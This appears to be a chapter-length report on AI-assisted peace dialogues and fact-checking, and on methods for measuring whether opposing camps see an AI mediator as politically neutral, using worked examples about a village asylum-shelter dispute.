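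Israeli Jews would not accept anyone justifying the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Some of the people preparing the next round worried that this red line would stop Palestinians from discussing why the attack happened. The Israeli and Palestinian facilitators agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not.

In the joint round, people answered questions anonymously in Hebrew, Arabic or English, and software translated the answers. Each person voted on a sample of other people's answers, and a model predicted how they would have voted on the rest. The organisers then used bridging to find answers that all three groups might support. They ranked each answer by its support in the group that agreed with it least, so an answer with 70% support in every group would rank above one with 95% in two groups and 40% in the third. They also used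 the bridging method from Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social media platform X add context to posts.

GPT-4 then listed the ideas in the chosen answers and wrote a short statement for each idea, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of all sides had to agree that the statements were fair. Finally, participants voted on every statement, and no AI was involved in counting the votes.

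The process produced ten public statements. Five were demands to world leaders, and at least 90% of each group agreed with every one. All three groups gave top priority to an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. The other five addressed people in the region, and at least 84% of each group agreed with them.

### Who the 84% were

About 138 people took an active part in the joint round, but far fewer voted on all the public statements.

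| | Joined the dialogue | Took an active part | Stayed to the last question | Voted on all ten statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | 140 | 109 | 92 | 50 |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 29 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 21 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The final vote was held in a separate session, so some voters may have missed the dialogue. The smallest group had only seven voters, so two changed votes could have lowered its agreement from 100% to 71%. The 84% figure must come from the Israeli Jews, because no number of votes out of 14 or 7 gives that percentage. It is the level of agreement with a statement about pressing governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace, which about eight of the 50 Israeli Jews did not endorse.

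Palestinians were also more likely than Israeli Jews to leave the dialogue early. Fewer than half of the Palestinians who joined reached the last question, compared with about two-thirds of the Israeli Jews. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Konya and colleagues do not say why people left, and poor internet connections or bad translations could explain the gap just as well as distrust.

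A bigger problem is that all the participants came from civil society organizations already committed to peace work. At least 92% of each group agreed that everyone must demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion, a level of agreement few people would expect from Israeli Jews in general. If such peacebuilders made up 5% of one side and 84% of them endorsed a text, but only 20% of everyone else did, support on that side would be about 23%.

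The organisers had also selected the statements. Bridging removes the answers that divide the groups, so the method itself accounts for part of the high agreement on what remains. ALLMEP reports in its summary that Jewish Israelis put more emphasis on relationships and trauma, while Palestinians focused on justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people on different sides agree more easily on vague statements than on specific ones. The statement "Recognize both sides' trauma", which doesn't commit anybody to much, won at least 93% agreement in each group.

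The result is still meaningful because many people at the time doubted that even peacebuilders could hold a constructive joint dialogue. An ALLMEP leader said real dialogue had felt impossible after 7 October.

### From peacebuilders to the public

In June 2025, ALLMEP repeated the exercise with more people, holding a dialogue and a follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, according to its *AI Pulse*. These participants still came from organisations that work for peace, but ALLMEP also began to survey representative samples of the general public, starting with Israelis. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes plans for what would be the first online panel in Palestine. ALLMEP's polling also informed joint Israeli–Palestinian proposals, developed in Paris, that went to G7 leaders, according to AAP's *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis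 with Joint Israeli-Palestinian Proposals in Hand*.

By September 2025, ALLMEP had results from the Israeli, Palestinian and American publics. It reports strong support for diplomacy and for a regional agreement that includes a Palestinian state, and far less support for annexation or a longer war.

These surveys partly solve the problem of organisers choosing whom to invite, but they measure each public's views separately. ALLMEP still describes dialogue between the two publics as an aspiration. Two publics can express compatible views in separate polls and still reject a joint text, for example because each side values it less once it learns that the other side likes it (reactive devaluation).

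### United Nations dialogues in Yemen and Libya

The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh's platform since 2020, according to Konya and colleagues. They mostly help a human mediator hear from people outside the negotiating room. In June 2020, the office of Martin Griffiths, the UN envoy for Yemen (OSESGY), used the platform to ask over 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire and the peace process. The office's article *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen* calls this the technology's first use in an active UN mediation.

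Both participants interviewed for the article valued the anonymity. Muna Luqman, who founded a Yemeni aid group, had heard praise even from people who were usually negative about the envoy's office. But she left most of the open-ended questions unanswered because the next one appeared before she could finish typing. Some of the Israeli and Palestinian participants also complained about the speed. A live format favours people who type fast and have a good connection, and such people may be more common on one side of a war.

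In Libya, the UN mission (UNSMIL) held a dialogue with about 1,000 young people in October 2020. It questioned another 1,000 Libyans in January 2021, after a committee of Libyan politicians had met in Geneva to discuss the country's transition. More than 70% of them thought the committee's results were positive, according to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021). ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* reports that Stephanie Williams, who led the mission at the time, said the dialogues pressured politicians to acknowledge public opinion.

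These UN accounts don't break down participation, trust or approval by side, so approval in one Libyan camp may have been much lower than the overall 70%. Griffiths acknowledged that such consultations are limited in whom they reach and represent.

*AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes a later project that the Finnish peace foundation CMI ran outside the UN. In early 2025, a WhatsApp chatbot interviewed 150 young people from seven political parties and groups. It asked ten open questions about a vision for Yemen that senior party figures had agreed on. Participants could reply by text or voice message whenever they had a connection, and 94% completed all the questions. AI tools then transcribed, translated and grouped the answers.

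Overall, 77% viewed the vision favourably and 8.7% were mainly negative. The critics' main concern was whether Yemen should stay united or the south should become independent. The vision assumes a single federal state, which gave supporters of southern independence a reason to reject it. Kufus does not report approval by party, so it is unclear whether the critics came mostly from one camp.

### Why people took part

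These projects show that people will use AI-assisted dialogue during a war, and that some will endorse a text together with people from the other side. They can't show why, because the organisers did several things at once to win trust. The Israeli and Palestinian participants were invited by a network they knew, in some cases personally by its leaders. They were anonymous and met with their own group first, and both Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the materials.

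The organisers also told people that the project used AI and held question-and-answer sessions about how it worked. Konya and colleagues report that some participants saw the language models as more impartial, while others remained sceptical. They suspect that talking to a "computer" helped people speak freely, but anonymity could have had the same effect without any AI.

Kufus thinks the young Yemenis took part largely because they trusted CMI, which had worked in Yemen for years, and because their party leaders had endorsed the project. He warns that an organisation without such a reputation may not get the same response. The party leaders had also nominated the participants, who may have answered all ten questions partly out of loyalty. If Kufus is right, the villagers of Engelen would want to know who sponsored an AI mediator before asking how it worked.

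### How Community Notes finds agreement

Konya and colleagues think it helped that participants had heard of one of their methods, the Community Notes algorithm. On X, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To judge this, the system fits a simple model to the ratings:

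*predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)*

The rater term is higher for people who tend to rate everything generously. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the system infers from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Negative numbers usually correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. When the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the rater's generosity and the two viewpoints, and X displays a note if this term passes a threshold.

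Suppose 100 raters score two notes from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Of these raters, 80 lean left, each with a viewpoint of –1, and 20 lean right, each with a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.2, every rater term is 0 and the threshold is 0.4.

| | Left's average | Right's average | Average of all 100 | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | –0.4 | 0.3 |
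| Shared note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (–1 × –0.4) = 0.9 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × –0.4) = 0.1 on the right. An ordinary average would rank this note first because the left has more raters. The bridging model displays only the shared note, although nobody likes it as much as the left likes the partisan one. The real system also pulls every note term towards zero, which makes notes with few ratings less likely to be displayed.

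Requiring approval from both sides means most disputed posts get no visible note. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of them, but X displayed one on only 3.3%. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate. If supporters of the Engelen shelter accused an opponent of inventing the noise readings, X could not display a note under the opponent's post confirming that the readings were real.

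Bridging also measures whether both camps approve of a note, not whether it is true, so a false note that both like would pass, while a true note that embarrasses one camp might not.

### What changed when AI wrote the notes

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) cites research suggesting that notes increase users' trust compared with professional fact-checks. The best evidence here broken down by political camp is how helpful raters find the notes, which is related to trust but not the same.

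X now also lets AI systems write notes, which it labels as AI-written. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these systems and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Their model of the ratings gives these estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
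|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

The left liked the AI notes more, the right liked them barely more, and no group liked them less, so the gap between left and right grew from about 0.03 to 0.11. An AI mediator could have the same problem if better drafts pleased one camp much more than the other, since the less pleased camp might start to wonder why.

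Raters tended to credit the AI notes with more neutral language and better sources. But they could see the AI label, so it is unclear how much their ratings reflect the label rather than the text.

X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This is a poor comparison because AI systems could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes got higher helpfulness scores, but there was no reliable difference in how many would have qualified for display.

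### Grok as a referee

Community Notes needs many raters, but Grok answers within seconds when somebody tags it in a public reply. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something, and another 12.5% involved a debate, with questions such as "Who is right?" The sample contains only some of Grok's replies and will have missed many repeat requests, so although 77% of users in it had asked Grok only once, this doesn't show that they gave up after one try.

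Users who ask Grok to check a post also don't necessarily accept it as a referee. Wack and Warren used another AI model to classify the requests in their data, and it labeled 24% as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person they are arguing with, who hasn't agreed to involve it.

Partisans also tend to choose different AI fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity, another chatbot that answered on X. Survey respondents rated Grok's answers as left-leaning that summer, so Republicans were probably not choosing it for their slant. Grok's reputation and its owner, Elon Musk, seem more likely reasons.

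Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. But when the researchers named the chatbot, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. This is some of the most direct evidence that an identity cue can make an AI referee more acceptable to one side than to the other.

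A chatbot's political slant may matter less than its name. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, each drawing mostly on news outlets from its own side. In two experiments, 705 Americans asked the chatbots about political headlines. Their trust in the headlines moved toward the chatbot's verdict even when they saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. The main exception was that a distant chatbot raised trust less when a true headline was also politically distant from the reader.

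These chatbots had no famous owner and no history of public rows, which may be why people from the other side listened to them. Participants had to consult a chatbot before rating a headline again, so their answers don't show whether they would have chosen it as a referee. They also followed its verdict even when it was wrong, so people's acceptance of an answer is poor evidence that the referee deserved their trust.

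Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time on a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were closer, at 57.9% and 59.3%. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. If an opponent of the Engelen shelter checked a claim with Grok and a supporter checked the same claim with Perplexity, they might end up arguing about which chatbot to believe.

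## How to measure whether both sides see a mediator as neutral

Most of the studies described so far report people's average judgment of an AI, and only some break it down by side. Their questions also differ, from whether a text was biased to whether a fact-check was helpful. Anyone who wants to know whether both camps in Engelen see a mediator as neutral has to decide what to ask and how to combine the answers.

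### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, who studies AI and political conflict at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a standard called maximum equal approval in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Researchers would survey each side about several answers and choose the one with the highest approval rate shared by both sides.

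Stray rejected a simpler standard, that a neutral AI changes nobody's mind. An AI trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide or distort any fact that might change them. If new measurements in Engelen showed that the police station was quieter than people thought, a good mediator would mention them even though some villagers might then change sides.

Counting each side's answers separately can reverse the ranking of two mediators. Suppose a village has tried two mediators in a dispute over the shelter, which 60% of villagers oppose and 40% support.

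| | Approval among opponents | Approval among supporters | Approval among all villagers | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator X | 70% | 66% | 68.4% | 66% |
| Mediator Y | 90% | 40% | 70% | 40% |

Mediator Y has the higher overall approval because opponents outnumber supporters, but most supporters reject it. Ranking the mediators by the lower of the two sides' approval figures puts X first. Averaging the two sides' figures also puts X first, by 68 to 65, but a mediator with 98% approval on one side and 40% on the other would average 69 and beat X.

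These figures are less certain when the survey is small. If 100 people on each side rated mediator X, the four-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The true gap between the camps could be 17 points, so a small gap in a small survey is weak evidence of balance.

### Choosing between drafts

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formal rule. The rule first discards any draft if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. The remaining drafts form the Pareto frontier, where switching drafts cannot raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The rule then picks the draft on the frontier with the smallest approval gap between the sides.

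| | Opponents | Supporters | Gap | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 45% | 45% | 0 | 45% |
| Draft B | 59% | 61% | 2 | 59% |
| Draft C | 90% | 60% | 30 | 60% |

Draft A is perfectly balanced, but the rule discards it because both camps prefer B. The rule then picks B over C because B has the smaller gap. Ranking by each draft's lower figure picks C instead.

The two methods would give the same result with unlimited drafts, because somebody could adjust the wording until both sides approved equally. Stray and colleagues also found that the choice of method made little difference to their results. But a mediator may have only three or four drafts to offer. Choosing C over B would lose the approval of one in 100 supporters and gain that of 31 in 100 opponents, which is worthwhile if the aim is to get signatures. The supporters might become suspicious, though, if they learned how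 much more the opponents liked C.

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and deportation. Each participant gave their own position on four issues and read one AI answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale on which 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

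| Answer | Average approval on the conservative side | Average approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, giving both sides equal space | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, with no instructions about sides | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, with no instructions about sides | 0.60 | 0.61 |

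Grok's ordinary answers were as balanced as the answers that gave both sides equal space, but both sides liked them less. The equal-space answers ranked best under the researchers' rule on 12 of the 20 issues. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers arguing for people's own side.

The loss was much bigger on some issues, reaching 26% among opponents of legal abortion. The equal-space answers gave each side a paragraph of the same length, so Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

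These results are encouraging, but 0.68 is slightly below "agree", and it is an average rating, not the share of people who approve. The participants were also reading answers to a stranger's question. Villagers who have to live with a compromise may be harder to please, so a trial in Engelen should report how many people on each side would sign the text.

### Objections to equal approval

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that even doing nothing can favour a side, and that developers can only approximate neutrality. Maximum equal approval is one way to approximate it, since it requires the two sides to approve of the text equally but doesn't require the text to have no effect on them. This approach also has several weaknesses.

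Anyone measuring whether both sides see a mediator as neutral has to decide who the sides are. Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue rather than by party, which was sensible because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Party would also be a poor guide to who opposes the shelter in Engelen. But there may be more than two sides there, including people who would accept 25 residents or a different building.

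Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides with a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group above a certain size. With four sides among 1,000 villagers, any such group of at least 250 gets one, and with ten sides, 100 people are enough. The organisers still choose the number of sides, and a small group could complain that they chose it to exclude that group.

An extreme faction can limit its whole camp's approval. If 30% of opponents reject any text that allows a shelter, no such text can win more than 70% of opponents. A faction can also lie about what it would accept. Suppose 66% of opponents and 70% of supporters really approve of one draft, while 80% of opponents and 55% of supporters approve of another. The first draft wins on two measures, because it has the smaller gap between the camps and the higher approval in the less satisfied camp. Now suppose enough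 opponents pretend to dislike both drafts to cut their camp's reported approval of each by 20 points. The first draft then has the approval of 46% of opponents and 70% of supporters, and the second has 60% and 55%. The second draft, which opponents really preferred, now wins on both measures.

Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, also warns that bad actors could game such measures. She works for the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground and prefers "multi-partiality" to neutrality, meaning that a mediator engages fairly with every side without necessarily treating them as morally equivalent. That would help with the swastikas in Engelen, which a mediator should not treat as one more perspective. But it leaves the mediator to decide which side is morally worse, and the side it judges worse is unlikely to stay in the mediation.

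Equal approval can also conflict with accuracy. A draft that left out the noise readings might please both camps slightly more than one that included them. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes how Google's Gemini, asked in 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, replied that it was up to each person to decide. Stray and colleagues tested only questions of values. They hope people will object to misleading arguments and so push answers towards the facts, but they have not tested this. It would be safer to check the facts separately and measure approval only for drafts that pass.

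The approval gap can also be zero when both camps are equally unhappy, for example if 20% of each approves of a draft. The Pareto step removes this draft if a better one is available, but if the mediator has written only bad drafts, one of them is still selected. Researchers therefore need to set a minimum in advance, such as 60% approval in each camp, and report if no draft reaches it.

Equal approval may seem unfair when one side is much more powerful. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule already gives a minority as much say as a majority, that openly favouring the weaker side could drive the other side away, and that the sides often disagree about who is weaker. Their reply is most convincing when power comes from numbers. In Engelen, the municipality's power comes from its right to decide, which it would keep even if both sides approved a text equally.

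### Asking people directly

The wording of a question can determine whether a survey detects bias. Besides measuring approval, Stray and colleagues asked readers whether each answer was fair, included their view, was biased against their view, and summarized the issue well. Readers who agreed with one of the favourable statements tended to agree with the others, and to say they would trust the AI and use it again.

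But people rated a balanced answer almost as fair as one that argued for their own side. Their agreement that the answer was "fair" was at most 2% lower on average for the balanced one. If the only question in a survey in Engelen were "Is this draft fair?", supporters could therefore give a high score to a draft written entirely for them. It would help to ask each villager whether the draft fairly includes the other camp's view as well as their own.

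People were also more willing to call an answer fair than to say they could trust the AI or would use it in future. Good ratings for an answer therefore overstate people's willingness to use the AI that wrote it. The strong link between approval and intended future use is only modestly reassuring, because participants answered all these questions within a few minutes and did not have to act on their answers.

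Blind paired comparisons, like those in the survey of anonymous answers from 24 models, make small differences easier to detect, because people don't have to agree on what a score of five out of seven means. However, they only show which text readers prefer, and readers may find both unacceptable. They also hide the mediator's identity, so a mediator that does well may lose support when the two sides find out who made it. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a new group of readers who see the names. The change on each side would show how much the names matter.

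### Swapping the parties

A swap test measures actual impartiality. Researchers give a mediator the same case twice, exchange the parties' names, and check whether its behaviour changes.

Suppose somebody in Engelen writes, "Go ahead with this and you'll regret it." In one version of the conversation the writer opposes the shelter, and in the other the writer supports it. The researchers run each version 100 times because a language model's replies vary. If the mediator rebukes the opponent 80 times and the supporter 60 times, it rebukes the opponent 20 percentage points more often for the same words, whether or not the villagers see it as neutral.

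The test works well for conduct such as rebukes, interruptions and speaking time. It is harder to apply to the substance of a dispute, because the two sides want different things and have had different experiences. For example, swapping the names in a message about swastikas on supporters' homes would describe an event that never happened. If the mediator responded differently to the swapped version, the difference might reflect the history rather than bias.

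Researchers can run the same test on the people judging the mediator. They could show some villagers a rebuke to an opponent of the shelter and others the same rebuke to a supporter. If each camp calls the rebuke fair only when it is aimed at the other camp, the complaints come from loyalty to a side rather than the mediator's conduct.

### Watching what people do

Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer because it usually takes effort or carries some risk. Researchers can offer each side a real choice between an AI mediator, a human one and none. They can record who leaves first and after which message, and whether people sign the final text under their own names. Some months later, they can check whether each side has done what it promised.

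All of these actions can have other causes. A villager may leave because her child is ill, or break an agreement because the COA broke it first. Briefly asking everyone who leaves why they left would help, though the people who distrust the mediator most may not answer.

The most demanding test is whether people use a mediator again after a disappointing result, since anyone may like a mediator that gave them what they wanted. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents have each used a mediator in a small dispute with a neighbour, and now have another dispute. The test compares how many of the disappointed people on each side choose the same mediator again.

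| | Got what they hoped for | Of these, returned | Got less than they hoped for | Of these, returned | Returned in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 60 | 54 | 40 | 20 | 74 |
| Opponents | 30 | 27 | 70 | 35 | 62 |

More supporters than opponents returned, entirely because opponents were disappointed more often. In both camps, 90% of the satisfied people and 50% of the disappointed ones came back, so the difference doesn't show that opponents trust the mediator less. Opponents may have been disappointed more often because they had higher hopes or weaker cases, or because the mediator leaned against them. A swap test could help to find out whether it did.

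### Automated tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Surveys and trials are slow, so AI companies use language models to grade other models' answers for political bias. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

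- dismissing the user's point of view
- echoing and amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models. The GPT-5 models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. Stray and colleagues also found that people approved less of answers to charged questions. A developer should therefore test a mediator on angry messages like those people in Engelen might write, not just polite summaries of the issue.

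OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, though. If one in 100 were political, the rate among political answers could be up to 1%. OpenAI researchers told Axios they saw room for improvement, and according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the public probably perceives more bias than the company measured.

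Anthropic's test is closer to a swap test. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political positions, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from 1,350 such pairs, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Anthropic also measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

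| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic considers the first four models about equal. It tested its own models with their usual background instructions, which include guidance on political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without background instructions. The results are also more than a year old, and Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

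A mediator could pass both companies' tests and still fail in a dispute. Anthropic scored only single replies to short requests, but a mediator has to stay even-handed over a long conversation in which one side may write more, write better or complain more.

### Whether AI graders see what people see

AI graders are consistent with one another. When Anthropic compared their verdicts on individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But graders that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. The lower human figure may partly reflect real differences between people on opposite sides, which a mediator's developer needs to know about.

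Even the AI graders applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one politely avoided the request, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive argument. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. Opponents of the shelter would probably notice if a mediator argued the supporters' case in full but said only that the issue was complex when asked for theirs.

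Hall writes that AI grades of political bias often differ from how Americans see the same text, though he gives no figures. He also argues that companies should not grade their own models, because a model may share the bias it is meant to detect and the public is unlikely to trust the result. Different methods can produce very different results for the same model. Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but readers in Hall's survey that year judged it the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results could be correct, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when nobody asks it to take a side.

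Asking a model to simulate a reader has similar problems. When Feroz and Kunst simulated readers of reworded headlines, all six models predicted that the rewording would work better on people who identified strongly with their political group. Real readers showed no such pattern. AI graders are still useful for checking thousands of drafts and finding the worst ones, but a developer should compare their ratings with those of real people from each camp before relying on them.

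### What the US government requires

Companies that sell language models to the US government must meet rules on political neutrality, but these rules do not generally require them to measure bias. The executive order against "woke" AI left the details to the White House budget office. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models.

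The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers from AI vendors. Agencies may also request bias test results if they think they need them. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors* overstated these requirements when it reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. The rules do not apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

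Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported in October that the Pentagon had given its buyers standard contract language and called compliance mandatory. The same month, Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described a new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the clause after industry objected. The clause now requires "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, but also lets the government run its own automated tests for bias. Vendors have seven days to report any significant change that makes a model's answers noticeably more biased.

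A municipality that uses an AI mediator could copy the seven-day rule. But none of these rules requires asking people on both sides what they think of a model's answers.

### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment on disputes like the one in Engelen could vary actual impartiality, transparency and identity cues independently, as follows:

1. Recruit equal numbers of people who support and oppose a local asylum shelter.
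2. Give each person a draft compromise that is either balanced or leans towards the other camp. People with no side in the dispute should first confirm that the two leaning drafts are equally slanted.
3. Give half of the participants a short explanation of how the system weighed both camps' statements, and give the rest none.
4. Tell half that a university built the system, and the rest that an organisation close to the other camp did.
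5. Assign all three at random, so that each camp has eight groups of the same size.

The explanation part resembles Stray's plan in *Politically Neutral AI* (2025) to show people answers with and without a description of the neutrality rule behind them.

Participants should first see the maker's name and any explanation, and say whether they would start working with the system. Everyone, including those who said no, should then read the draft, since otherwise only the more trusting people would judge it. Finally, they should say whether they would sign it and whether they would use the system for a real follow-up discussion, which the researchers then hold. If the makers' names are false, the researchers must tell participants afterwards. The researchers could avoid this deception by having both organisations actually provide a system.

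The researchers analyse each camp separately. Suppose these are the percentages of opponents who accept the mediator:

| Draft | Stated maker | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | University | 60% | 64% |
| Balanced | Refugee charity | 40% | 44% |
| Leans towards supporters | University | 50% | 54% |
| Leans towards supporters | Refugee charity | 30% | 34% |

On average, 52% of opponents accept the mediator when the draft is balanced and 42% when it leans towards supporters, so slant lowers acceptance by 10 percentage points. The charity's name lowers it by 20 points, and the explanation raises it by four. In this example, a developer would gain more acceptance among opponents by finding a better sponsor than by removing the slant. The supporters' results might show the opposite, and combining the two camps would hide that.

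These figures would apply only to the versions tested. A bigger slant might reduce perceived neutrality more than any maker's name would, so the result could not establish that identity cues always matter more than actual impartiality.

### How many people the experiment needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people in each of the two groups being compared:

*n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²*

Here p is the expected acceptance rate and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, both as fractions. The constant 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 10 points around an acceptance rate of 50%, they need 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 400 people per group. Halving the difference to five points quadruples the number to 1,600.

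The example design is efficient because every comparison uses all 800 opponents, even though each of the eight groups has only 100. Of the 800, 400 get the balanced draft and 400 get the leaning one, and the same 800 are also split in half by maker and by explanation. The study needs another 800 supporters, for a total of 1,600 participants. One village is unlikely to provide that many, so the researchers would have to recruit in many places with similar disputes.

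Live discussions need more people, because members of a group influence one another. With groups of five and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, the study would need 560 people instead of 400. Testing three causes in two camps also makes six comparisons, so even if nothing had any effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison looked significant. The researchers should therefore say in advance which comparisons matter most, or use a stricter threshold for significance.

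Detecting when one cause changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction, takes many more people than detecting an average effect. For example, an explanation might add eight points under the charity's name and nothing under the university's, for an average of four. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a 10-point average effect, so each camp would need 3,200 people. A five-point interaction would take 12,800 per camp.

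Testing whether slant matters more to opponents than to supporters also means testing an interaction. To detect a 10-point difference between the camps, researchers need 1,600 people in each camp, twice as many as they need to measure the effect of slant within one camp. A significant effect among opponents but not among supporters does not by itself show that the camps differ.

Researchers need fewer participants if each person judges several texts. Feroz and Kunst calculated that 170 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a small interaction effect, partly because each person rated ten headlines, some in their original form and some reworded. This design works for headlines and perhaps for short drafts, but not for whole mediations, because someone can't go through the same dispute with ten different mediators.
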